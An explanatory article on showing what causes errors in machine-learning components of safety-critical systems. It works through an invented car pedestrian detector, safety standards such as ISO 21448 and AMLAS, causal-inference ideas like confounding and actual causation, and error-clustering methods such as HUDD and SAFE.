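# Showing what causes machine-learning errors, and why rare out-of-distribution inputs make it hard

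## Safety arguments for machine-learning components, and the errors they must explain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. Some systems now contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from example data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The safety case for such a system has to state how often the model makes errors and why.

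An explanation of why a model makes an error is a causal claim, and tests can help settle whether it is true. For example, an engineer might think a model misses people because they are partly hidden, or because the training images showed too few partly hidden people. Tests help least with inputs unlike anything in the training data, which are rare and have no generally accepted definition.

### A pedestrian detector and its safety case

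An invented example is a car with automatic emergency braking. All figures given for it are also invented. A camera behind the windscreen takes 30 images a second. A neural network, a model built from layers of simple numerical units, draws a box around each pedestrian it finds in an image. Other software follows the boxes from one image to the next, compares them with radar readings, and applies the brakes if a person is in the way.

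The claim "it detects pedestrians" is too vague to check. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that such a requirement does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the detector must still find, or how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. For the invented car, a usable claim might be that the detector finds every person who is at least a metre tall, at least one-third visible and no more than 40 metres away, that it never misses the same person in more than five consecutive images, and that exceptions stay below a rate fixed in advance.

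The claim holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. This car's ODD covers town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lamps, in dry weather or rain but not snow. Nobody can check every possible image from those streets, so the safety case generalizes from samples to all of them, and a reviewer mostly has to judge how sound that inference is.

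ODD is easy to confuse with OOD, which stands for "out-of-distribution". An OOD input is unlike those the model was trained on, though researchers disagree about how to define "unlike" precisely. Being OOD is different from being outside the ODD. A person in a carnival costume on a dry street at noon is inside the ODD and may well be OOD. A snowy street is outside this car's ODD even if the training set contains thousands of them.

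### Why tracing faults to code is not enough

With hand-written software, engineers start from a specification, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and trace a malfunction back to the lines responsible. The established standards depend on this process. In a talk abstract published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), Burton says that ISO 26262 (electronics in road vehicles), IEC 61508 (electronic safety systems in general) and DO-178C (airborne software) rely on explicit requirements and on behaviour that designers can fix in advance.

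The detector still needs that kind of assurance because it runs on ordinary software and an ordinary chip, where a division by zero is as dangerous as ever. But the network can carry out every multiplication as designed and still fail to detect a child. Burton argues that the older methods suit the platform that trains and runs the model, but are poorly suited to errors caused by the trained model's limitations.

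One obstacle is specifying the task. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) discusses an earlier observation that machine-learning tasks are often difficult or impossible to specify, and that this is often deliberate, because a team with a specification might not need machine learning. A single high-definition image consists of more than six million numbers, and no one knows how to write a rule over those numbers that picks out pedestrians. Engineers instead supply images with boxes already drawn around the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes come close to those. The data set therefore serves as the specification. If it contains hardly any people behind parked vans, the specification has a gap that no document records.

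The other obstacle is that people often cannot interpret the finished model's internal logic, as Smith and colleagues note. When the model fails to detect a child, the error results from a very large number of parameters acting together, so there is no faulty line of code for an inspector to find. Paterson and colleagues conclude that established software assurance methods do not apply to machine-learning components, and that these components need their own methods that explicitly cover data collection and training.

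### From a cause in the data to a car that does not brake

Burton proposes a five-step chain for explaining errors that an investigator cannot trace to code. It builds on an older model of how computer systems fail, set out by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", which means that someone has to judge what the cause was. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input, called the activation pattern, makes it active.

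Burton applies this to trained models. The insufficiency corresponds roughly to the dormant fault, and the triggering condition to the activation pattern.

| Step | Meaning | One missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A limitation in the training data or in the model's design | The training images show few people partly hidden by parked vehicles |
| Insufficiency | A lasting weakness of the trained model | The detector generalises poorly to partly hidden people |
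| Triggering condition | A property of the input or scene that exposes the weakness | A child steps out from behind a van, visible only from the chest up |
| Error | A wrong output of the model | The network draws no box around the child |
| Failure | An error that the rest of the system does not catch, so that the system can act unsafely | Neither the radar comparison nor the tracking makes up for the missing box, and the car brakes too late |

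The weakness exists from the day training ends, but it may have no effect for months while the car drives on streets without parked vans. When the child appears, the network misses them in the first image, which is an error but not yet a failure. The radar may still detect a moving object, and the car brakes. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, and much of safety engineering is about making sure they don't. Burton sorts the available measures by which of these stages they address. Work done before release, such as collecting better training data, acts on the causes and the insufficiency. Measures in operation, such as plausibility checks or a second sensor, are meant to stop the remaining errors from becoming failures.

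Authors use these terms slightly differently. For Avižienis and colleagues, a component can fail without the larger system failing, and the component's failure then counts as a fault in that system. In their terms, the missing box would be a failure of the detector and a fault from the standpoint of the brakes. Here, "error" always means the model's wrong output, and "failure" always means a failure of the whole system.

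Smith and colleagues measure a model's error against the true or optimal answer rather than against a requirement, so a box ten centimetres too far to the left is slightly wrong even though it does no harm. A model can also cause harm without making an error in this sense. In one example, a lane-keeping function correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply and accurately estimates the distance to them, and the car may drift into the neighbouring lane. Burton's chain includes a wrong output, so it does not fit this case well. The developers either specified the wrong thing for the model to find or left something out of its data, and they have to look for such mistakes when they set the requirements.

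The chain is also simpler than most accidents. Avižienis and colleagues observe that a system failure is often found later to have come from several coexisting faults. They also describe "elusive" faults, which are activated only by intricate combinations of circumstances that are rare and very hard to reproduce. They had conventional software in mind, but the description would also fit a detector that fails only when a person in a dark coat is beside a van at dusk.

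### What ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". The specification may be insufficient, for example if it doesn't require the detector to find people in wheelchairs, or the detector's performance may be insufficient if it is required to find them but fails. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain that ISO 21448, unlike the older ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise without a software bug or hardware defect, when a condition on the road exposes a latent weakness.

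A manufacturer who follows ISO 21448 sets criteria for acceptable risk and then searches for triggering conditions. The aim is to find as many unknown conditions as possible, so that engineers can deal with them and few remain unknown. According to ASAM, an industry body for automotive standards, the manufacturer must then show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe is low enough. More testing can strengthen the evidence for the first claim more or less indefinitely. OOD inputs fall under the second claim, for which evidence is much harder to get.

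ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It was still a draft when Burton and Herd described it as based on ISO 21448, but ISO has since published it.

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method rather than a standard. Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages: fixing the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification, and deployment in the real system. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument, which developers fill in with evidence. The scope comes first because a safety claim only has meaning for a particular system, with its surroundings and hazards. If the detector breaks a requirement under some conditions during verification, the team analyses those conditions and may return to earlier stages to revise the requirements or gather more data.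 This depends on diagnosing the cause correctly, because a team that misreads what the failed images have in common will collect the wrong data.

### Why an error rate is not enough

It would be simpler to skip the diagnosis, count the errors on a large test set, and compare the rate with a limit. Suppose the invented detector gets 20,000 test images with one pedestrian in each, and misses 40 of them, or 0.2%. In 200 of the images the person is partly hidden, and the detector misses 20 of those (10%). In the other 19,800 the person is in full view, and it misses another 20 (about 0.1%). The overall rate is a weighted average,

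$$e = p \, e_{\text{hidden}} + (1-p) \, e_{\text{visible}}$$

where *p* is the share of people who are partly hidden. In the test set *p* is 1%. In a district with cars parked along every kerb it might be 5%, and the same detector would then miss about 0.6% of pedestrians, three times the measured rate, with no change to the model at all.

Burton argues that the true error rate depends on how probable each input is in operation, and nobody can fully describe those probabilities for something as varied as road traffic. A measured rate is a proxy because it counts every test sample equally. It applies to the road only to the extent that the test images match the road in the respects that affect the detector. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual rates an "assurance gap", and expect engineers to need qualitative arguments as well as statistics to close it.

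By testing on images drawn at random from real driving, a manufacturer can estimate the error rate reliably for the streets and season sampled, without knowing what causes the errors. But the estimate may not hold when the car goes on sale in another city, or when the city changes its parking rules. An engineer who knows that partial cover causes the misses can check how common it is under the new conditions and revise the estimate. Without that knowledge, the engineer can't tell which of the many differences between two cities matter. A wrong diagnosis may be worse than none, since it directs attention to a difference that has no effect.

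An error rate also does not show how the errors cluster. Tracking software can easily bridge ten missed images scattered over a long drive, but ten in a row last a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than four and a half metres. Burton notes that later processing may filter out sporadic errors, while consecutive ones can be harder to detect. We should expect consecutive misses when the same triggering condition, such as a parked van, persists from image to image.

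The choice of remedy also depends on the cause of the error. Burton's worked analysis of a pedestrian detector matches error types with causes and countermeasures, and it traces poor generalisation to different causes. When the detector generalises poorly and misses pedestrians because the task was underspecified, Burton proposes a balanced training set before release and a comparison with other sensors in operation. When it generalises poorly and raises false alarms because conditions have shifted away from the training data, the analysis offers no remedy before release, only the detection of out-of-distribution inputs while the system runs.

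### Two links that need separate evidence

The step from error to failure concerns the whole car, and engineers can study it by feeding wrong detections into the braking system. Two causal questions about the model itself come earlier in the chain.

One link runs from the triggering condition to the error. To find out whether this trained detector misses the child because of the partial cover, the dusk or the colour of the coat, we keep the model fixed and vary the scene. The other link runs from the data or the model's design to the insufficiency. To find out whether the detector is weak on partly hidden people because the training set had too few of them, we keep the scene fixed and compare the detector with one trained or built differently.

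Evidence that partial cover causes the network to miss children is not evidence that a shortage of training images caused this weakness. The software might, for example, shrink each image before the network processes it, reducing a child's head and shoulders to a handful of pixels. A thousand new photographs of half-hidden children would then be a waste of money. A manufacturer that only wants the car to slow down beside rows of parked vans needs to show only that cover causes the misses, but one that claims to have fixed the weakness with new data must also show that the shortage caused it.

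Burton calls for this kind of work, using engineering judgement and statistical correlations between properties of the inputs, the models and the safety evidence. Correlations are only modest evidence for a causal claim. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps to close before AI-based systems reach a level of integrity comparable with that of conventional safety-critical systems.

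One of the safety arguments that Burton and Herd examine relies on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They warn that the difficulty of showing what caused an error can undermine confidence in this argument, and that the problem is worse because OOD inputs are rare and not sufficiently defined. The argument depends on OOD inputs occurring on the road and contributing measurably to failures. Supporting it requires separating the failures they cause from those caused by other weaknesses in the same model. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a person in a carnival costume who is also half hidden behind a van. The manufacturer can learn something about the value of an OOD detector from this miss only if the costume made the difference, and the records may contain no other carnival costumes for comparison.

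## What it takes to show that something caused an error

The claim that the carnival costume caused the miss is about one image. It differs from the claim that carnival costumes make the detector miss more people, which is about a whole class of images, and either can be true without the other. Even if costumes raise the miss rate a good deal, the detector might also have missed this person in a plain grey coat.

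Courts separate the claim that something can cause a harm from the claim that it did so in a particular case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the particular women whose cases the court examined. The court did not accept that Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses of 40 mg or less. It was willing to consider that the drug can do so at 80 mg, but did not accept that it had caused the disease in the individual cases.

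Suppose engineers suspect that low sun causes errors in the invented car's detector. Low sun is then a candidate cause, a property that someone suspects of producing errors but has not yet tested by changing it. The general claim is that low sun raises the detector's miss rate, while the single-case claim is that it caused a particular miss last Tuesday evening.

A manufacturer needs the general claim to decide whether to exclude low sun from the ODD, collect more sunset images or fit a hood over the lens, because these decisions concern future drives. An accident investigator needs the single-case claim. So does an engineer who wants to know how many past failures an OOD detector could have prevented, because getting that number requires judging each failure individually.

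The single-case claim is usually the harder one to support, though it is very easy to assert. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1843 that it is usually much easier to find out what a cause does than what caused a given effect. *CorrectAD* (2025), which describes a system for improving the path planning of self-driving cars, includes a prompt that gives an AI model the planned path and video of a collision from six viewpoints, then asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. A typical answer is "Yes, 0.8", where the number expresses confidence in a judgement about the video and does not come from running the planner again in better weather.

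### The average effect of a condition

Test records show how often the detector misses people when the sun happens to be low. We can write this as P(error | X=1), where X=1 means low sun, X=0 means any other light, and the vertical bar means "given". The general claim is about something else, namely how often the detector would miss people if somebody could set the sun low and leave everything else alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X=1) for this. The average effect of low sun is then

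$$P(\text{error} \mid do(X=1)) - P(\text{error} \mid do(X=0))$$

The formula takes the miss rate the car would have if every scene it meets had a low sun, and subtracts the miss rate it would have if those same scenes had a different light.

Changing one factor while holding the others fixed is an intervention. *Causality, mediation and time* describes what this means in a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on X deletes the arrows that point into X and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Normally the hour and the direction of the street determine whether the sun is low in the picture. Under do(X=1) the experimenter determines it, so the hour and the street no longer affect it.

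We can estimate P(error | X=1) from observations alone if we have enough of them. But predicting the result of an intervention requires either an experiment or an explicit model of the causal paths between exposure and outcome, including any common causes of the two, as *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* explains for wildlife data.

### A low sun that has no effect

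Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 test frames (single camera images) with one pedestrian in each. The sun is low in 1,000 of them. The detector misses 10% of distant pedestrians and 1% of near ones, whether or not the sun is low.

| | Distant pedestrian | Near pedestrian | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 80 missed of 800 (10%) | 2 missed of 200 (1%) | 82 missed of 1,000 (8.2%) |
| Other light | 180 missed of 1,800 (10%) | 72 missed of 7,200 (1%) | 252 missed of 9,000 (2.8%) |

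Low sun appears to almost triple the miss rate in the right-hand column only because 80% of the low-sun frames show distant pedestrians, compared with 20% of the other frames. In the other two columns, low sun makes no difference.

This could easily happen if the test team drove down a long, straight avenue in the evenings and through narrow streets at midday. The test schedule would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the candidate cause and the error and so makes them appear linked. When the sun was low, the cars would be on the avenue, where most pedestrians are far away. Since the schedule would affect the misses only through distance, comparing frames at the same distance would remove its influence.

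To get a single figure for the average effect, we weight the two distance groups by their share of all 10,000 frames. There are 2,600 distant pedestrians, or 26%, and so

$$P(\text{error} \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_{d} P(\text{error} \mid X=x, D=d)\,P(D=d) = 0.26 \times 10\% + 0.74 \times 1\% = 3.34\%$$

where *D* is the distance group. The answer is 3.34% for low sun and 3.34% for other light, and the difference is zero.

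The calculation depends on the assumption that, among frames at the same distance, whether the sun was low carries no information about how the detector would have performed under either kind of light. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls this condition "conditional exchangeability". It holds in this example because we made up the numbers. On a real avenue, people might wear darker coats in the evening or walk in larger groups, and we would need to add a column for each such difference. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of object detection in bad weather, concludes that there are so many confounding factors that testers need both simulated and real data.

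Controlling for more variables can also hide a real effect. If low sun causes misses by washing out the contrast, comparing only frames of equal contrast would hide the effect of the sun. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) make a related point about images in general in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*: the pixels are effects of what is in the scene, so an analyst cannot simply hold them constant.

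Published analyses of detection errors often look like the right-hand column of the table. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys studies that break errors down by distance, occlusion, weather and similar conditions. These breakdowns are good for finding candidate causes, but a breakdown by weather alone has the same weakness as the comparison of 8.2% with 2.8%.

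*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses a more careful design to examine a detector that uses LiDAR, a laser-based distance sensor. It leaves out night scenes so that the clear and rainy frames do not also differ in lighting. It still treats distance and rain only as potential triggering conditions, and states that it does not show that they initiate hazardous behaviour. It measures distance to the box that the detector draws, because a false detection has no real car to measure the distance to. That wouldn't work for missed pedestrians, who have no box, so their distance has to come from human labels or another sensor.

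### What happens if nobody recorded the distance

Without the distance column, the manufacturer has only the miss rates of 8.2% in low sun and 2.8% otherwise. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives bounds that show how little these rates establish by themselves. The detector missed 82 people in the 1,000 low-sun frames, but we don't know how many it would have missed in the other 9,000 if the sun had been low there too. It might have missed none of those people or all of them, so the miss rate under do(X=1) lies between 0.82% and 90.82%. By the same reasoning, the rate under do(X=0) lies between 2.52% and 12.52%. The average effect of low sun on the miss rate could therefore be anything from a fall of 11.7 percentage points to a rise of 88.3.

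We can rule out the extremes because of what we know about cameras and streets, but the counts alone are consistent with them. More frames of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, because we still wouldn't have observed the same scenes in the other light.

*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty in root-cause analysis, where engineers compare data from a normal system with data from a failing one. In its simplest case, a hidden factor influences two variables, X and Y, and only the mechanism behind X has changed, but the data may also fit the explanation that both mechanisms changed. Sometimes a further mathematical constraint rules out one of these explanations. The paper's program looks for every such constraint indirectly, by searching for causal models that can reproduce both data sets. In simulations where two earlier methods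 failed, it found exactly the right set of causes about 80% of the time. When the constraints leave more than one explanation possible, no analysis of the same data can show which is right.

The pedestrian team is in a better position because it still has the images. It can label the distances later if someone thinks to check distance.

### Whether low sun caused one particular miss

To decide whether low sun caused a single miss, one can apply the "but for" test that courts use and ask whether the detector would have found the person if the sun had not been low. This is a counterfactual test because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. Dawid and Musio point out that the answer depends on the alternative chosen. For example, whether 80 mg of a drug made a patient ill may depend on whether the alternative was 40 mg or none. For the detector, the alternative to low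 sun might be a noon sun, an overcast sky, or a low sun behind the car. The term "low sun" can also be ambiguous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the sun's altitude were the most influential weather factors, and that the trouble was greatest when thick fog and low sun coincided. In that paper, however, low sun stands for dim light, whereas an engineer talking about sunset usually means glare.

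Once the alternative is fixed, we can ask how likely it is that the condition made the difference. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity, PN, as

$$PN = P(Y_{X=0} = \text{false} \mid X = 1,\; Y = \text{true})$$

*Y* means that the detector misses the person, and the subscript means "if X had been 0". PN is the probability that the detector would have found the person if the sun had not been low, given that the sun was low and the detector missed them.

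Epidemiologists often estimate PN from the relative risk (RR), the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among the unexposed, using PN = 1 − 1/RR. PN therefore exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2, and courts have often used an RR above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. The crude figures for the detector give an RR of 8.2/2.8, or about 2.9, and a PN of about 0.66. A court using this criterion would decide that low sun probably caused the miss, even though low sun has no effect on the miss rate.

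As Tian and Pearl show, the formula depends on two assumptions. One is the absence of confounding, which fails here. They derive a correction for it,

$$PN = \left(1 - \frac{1}{RR}\right) + \frac{P(\text{error} \mid X=0) - P(\text{error} \mid do(X=0))}{P(X=1,\ \text{error})}$$

and for our numbers the second term is (0.028 − 0.0334)/0.0082, or about −0.66. It cancels the crude estimate exactly, and PN comes out as zero.

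The other assumption is that low sun never prevents a miss. Without it, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. The detector missed 80 of the 800 distant pedestrians in low sun, and it would also have missed 80 of them in other light. These might be the same 80 people, in which case the sun caused none of the misses. Or they might be 80 entirely different people, because glare hid some pedestrians while warm side light made others stand out against a dark wall. In that case, the sun caused all 80 misses and prevented 80 others. The rates are the same either way, so an average effect of zero doesn't rule out the sun as the cause of a particular miss.

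Dawid and Musio show that measuring more variables can narrow the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using partly known causal diagrams. For a patient, a narrower range may be the best anyone can get.

### Two causes that would each have been enough

The but-for test is known to fail when either of two conditions would have been enough to cause the error. Suppose a detector misses a child who is half hidden behind a van and standing in strong glare, and either the van or the glare alone would have caused the miss. Removing just one of them would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause under the test, which would leave the miss without a cause.

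Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revises an influential attempt to repair this. Variables describe the situation, and equations state how each depends on the others. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The facts and the outcome both really occurred.
- Changing those facts would have removed the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they really had.
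- No smaller part of the set would do.

For the child behind the van, neither the glare nor the van alone meets the second condition, but changing both removes the miss. The cause is therefore the pair, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". Two earlier versions of the definition counted each as a cause in its own right, because they let an analyst imagine the van gone while testing the glare. The newer wording preserves a distinction that matters to engineers. If the detector fails only when glare and cover coincide, each passes the but-for test, and fixing either weakness prevents the error. If either alone is enough to cause the miss, fixing only one does not prevent the error in this scene.

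Some authors also grade causes. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a "causal responsibility" score that depends on how many other things must change along with the cause before the output flips. That number is zero for a but-for cause and one for the glare, since the van would also have to be removed.

Sometimes one cause produces an effect before another can. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this "preemption" and distinguishes it from "overdetermination", in which both causes operate. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

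In the car example, suppose glare saturates the image and the camera software discards saturated images before the network processes them. Even without the glare, the network would have missed the half-hidden child. To test whether the glare caused the miss, we remove it while holding fixed the fact that the network did not overlook the child in an image it processed. The miss then disappears, so the glare is a cause. The van is not a cause, whatever we hold fixed. An engineer who looked only at the final output could not tell this case from the earlier one, and might spend months on the wrong part of the software.

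That verdict depends on the model including a variable for the discarding step. Halpern uses the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started, and shows that adding variables for how the fire came about turns each "part of a cause" into a cause. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes judgements of actual causation somewhat subjective. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl had already restricted their definition to claims about a particular model in a particular context.

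Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and sets out twelve formal definitions. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. But he proves that all three Halpern–Pearl versions accept any cause that passes the plain but-for test, so an investigator needs the refinements mainly when that test fails and several causes might have overlapped. In that case, the investigator's report should list the variables considered, since another investigator who considered more variables could reach a different verdict.

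### What is easier than in medicine, and what is harder

No one can both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. Dawid and Musio explain that no data can therefore directly show how one patient's two possible outcomes are related, and the probability of necessity depends on that relationship. A trained detector is much easier to test. With its parameters fixed, it produces the same boxes for the same image, and engineers can alter the image and run the detector again. If they could restage the 80 missed distant pedestrians in other light, they would see directly whether the detector still missed the same 80 people.

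Where Goyal and colleagues can control how the images are generated, they compute the average effect of a property by changing it in each image, recording the difference in the model's output, and averaging the differences. This reverses Mill's order of difficulty, because they derive the general effect from the single cases.

Changing a feature of the input can show whether it affects a network's answers, which a correlation alone cannot. In one experiment, each image contained one bar, and the network had to report whether it was horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When the researchers switched the colour in the test images, the network's answers did not change, so colour had no effect on them. TCAV, a method that scores concepts by correlation, nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

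The difficulty is that the detector receives pixels, while the safety case is about sun, coats and vans. Pixels are easy to change. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) apply Halpern's definition to image classifiers by masking pixels, which takes about six seconds per image for one standard network. They find small groups of pixels that are enough alone to produce the original label. In one photograph that the network labels "ladybug", such a group also produces "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the label to a young newt. More information can evidently make an image model's answer worse, so the assumption that low sun never prevents a miss looks risky too.

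Masking a patch of pixels, however, changes only the image, not a property of the scene such as the height of the sun. Goyal and colleagues note that changing a property of the scene requires a process that produces images, and that the measured effect depends on that process. Their definition also assumes that one property can change while all the others stay the same. But a low sun also lengthens shadows, reddens the light and makes people shade their eyes. An engineer has to decide which of these changes are part of "low sun" and which are separate factors to hold constant.

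Software that generates the altered image can reintroduce confounding. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator trained on streets where cars and bicycles occur together may draw cars when asked for bicycles. Similarly, a generator trained on the evening drives down the avenue might move the pedestrian further away when it lowers the sun. The detector would then miss more people, and someone reading the test results would attribute the extra misses to the sun alone, although the distance had also changed.

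### Whether reliable prediction would be enough

An engineer may object that there is no need to show causes, because a car only needs a good predictor of when its detector is likely to be wrong, whether or not that predictor identifies a cause. Dawid and Musio class forecasting as a purely statistical task. Engineers can check forecasts against what happens, whereas causal conclusions from observational data depend on assumptions that Dawid and Musio describe as "generally untestable in practice".

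The low-sun example gives the objection some support. Suppose the car slows down whenever the sun is low. In the test data, this rule applies to 10% of the frames but covers 82 of the 334 misses, or about 25%. The rule is useful even though the low sun doesn't cause the misses.

Now the manufacturer sells the car in a city where 20% of pedestrians are distant in every kind of light. The miss rate is 2.8% at both sunset and noon. The rule still slows the car in 10% of the frames, but it now covers only 10% of the misses, which is no better than slowing down at random. The detector hasn't changed, but the correlation came from one team's driving schedule, which doesn't apply in the new city. A rule that slows the car where sight lines are long would probably still work here, because distance does make this detector miss people. The detector itself can also rely on such correlations, and Burton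 lists spurious correlations in the training data as one cause of false alarms.

The manufacturer's remedies also change the conditions. Suppose the manufacturer fits a hood over the lens to keep out low sun. Going by the crude figures, the miss rate in those frames should fall from 8.2% to 2.8%, but it will stay at 8.2%. Dawid and Musio separate forecasting from decision for this reason. Someone choosing between two actions needs to know what would happen under each, and confounding can make that comparison wrong even when the forecasts are excellent.

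So the objection holds for a warning system on familiar roads, as long as someone keeps checking the predictor, but not for a claim that a remedy works or that a measured error rate will carry over to a new city. Causal knowledge has limits too, since a sharper camera could weaken the effect of distance. But an engineer who knows that distance causes the misses would know to test again when the camera changes. A manufacturer who knew only the correlation would find out that the low-sun rule had stopped working only after the system had missed pedestrians.

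## Finding candidate causes among recorded errors

Engineers have to suspect a cause, such as low sun, before they can compare misses in low sun with misses in other light. They can find candidates by starting from known weaknesses of other neural networks and asking what errors each would produce. They can also start from their own detector's errors and look for what these have in common. Burton expects a team to need both methods.

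### Working forward from known weaknesses

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established way of working forward. For a pump, engineers list how each part can fail, what might bring that about and what would follow. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector is an FMEA of this kind, with the insufficiencies of a trained model in place of broken parts. It also lists things to measure. Three of its entries, in plainer words, are:

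| Error | Weakness or cause | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation, because nobody fully specified the task | How much of the ODD the training set covers |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness, so that slight changes in the input can change the output | How much disturbance the detector tolerates |
| False alarm | Spurious correlations in the training data | How separately the network represents different concepts |

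A team can draw up such a table before recording any errors, so the table can include conditions too rare to turn up in a test. But its entries are broad categories. "Spurious correlations" becomes a candidate cause only when somebody specifies the correlation, for example that the detector draws a box beside an empty pushchair because the training images always showed an adult behind one. The table also can't show which of these weaknesses a particular detector has, and it leaves out any that nobody thought of.

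### Sorting recorded errors into groups

Working backward from errors to their causes is simple when there are 40 errors, because an engineer can look at them all, but with several thousand, people get tired and overlook things. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) proposed HUDD, a method that sorts the error images before an engineer looks at them. They tried it on six networks: four that monitor a driver's gaze, drowsiness, head position and facial landmarks, one that recognises traffic signs, and one that decides whether a person is wearing glasses.

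HUDD works as follows:

1. Run the network on a labelled test set and keep the images it gets wrong.
2. For each of these images, calculate how much each neuron contributed to the output. The calculation starts from the output score and goes back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The resulting grid of numbers for a layer is a heatmap.
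3. Measure how far apart two images *a* and *b* are by comparing their heatmaps *H* number by number, after rescaling them to a common range:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left(H_a[i,j] - H_b[i,j]\right)^2}$$

4. Merge the closest images into clusters, and choose the number of clusters beyond which adding more barely makes them tighter. Do this for every layer and keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
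5. Look at a few images from each cluster and name what they share.

The head-position network got 1,580 of its 2,825 test images wrong, and HUDD sorted these into 17 clusters. An engineer who inspects five images from each cluster sees 85 images, or about 5% of the errors.

A simulator had drawn the images for this network, so the researchers knew the exact settings behind each one, such as the angle of the head. For each cluster and each setting *p* they calculated

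$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } p \text{ in the cluster}}{\text{variance of } p \text{ among all error images}}$$

A cluster counted as explained if the variance of some setting fell by at least half and the setting's average lay near a value marked in advance as likely to cause errors, such as an angle on the border between two head positions. This was true of 15 of HUDD's 17 clusters for head position, 13 of 15 for gaze and 8 of 14 for drowsiness.

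These results show that the clusters often match causes the researchers already found plausible. The images in the two unexplained head-position clusters showed white teeth, which the training images did not, and Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the teeth confused the network. Starting from the errors thus produced a candidate cause that nobody had listed beforehand. It remains a guess until somebody edits those images to close the mouth and runs the network on them again.

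HUDD needs access to the network's internal calculations, which a manufacturer that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a method, SAFE, that replaces the heatmaps with the output of VGG-16, a separate network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. VGG-16 turns each error image into 512 numbers, which SAFE condenses to 256. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups images where many lie close together and sets isolated ones aside as "noise". Over ten runs, SAFE explained a median of 90% of clusters for head position, 86% for gaze and 100% for drowsiness, at least as well as HUDD did on this measure.

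However, the two methods found different numbers of clusters, so we can't read the number of clusters as the number of causes. For the glasses network, HUDD found 14 and SAFE typically found two. For drowsiness, HUDD found 14 and SAFE about 26. SAFE also groups images by the features VGG-16 extracts from them, and uses the tested network only to determine which images to include. Two images can have similar VGG-16 features even though the tested network got them wrong for different reasons.

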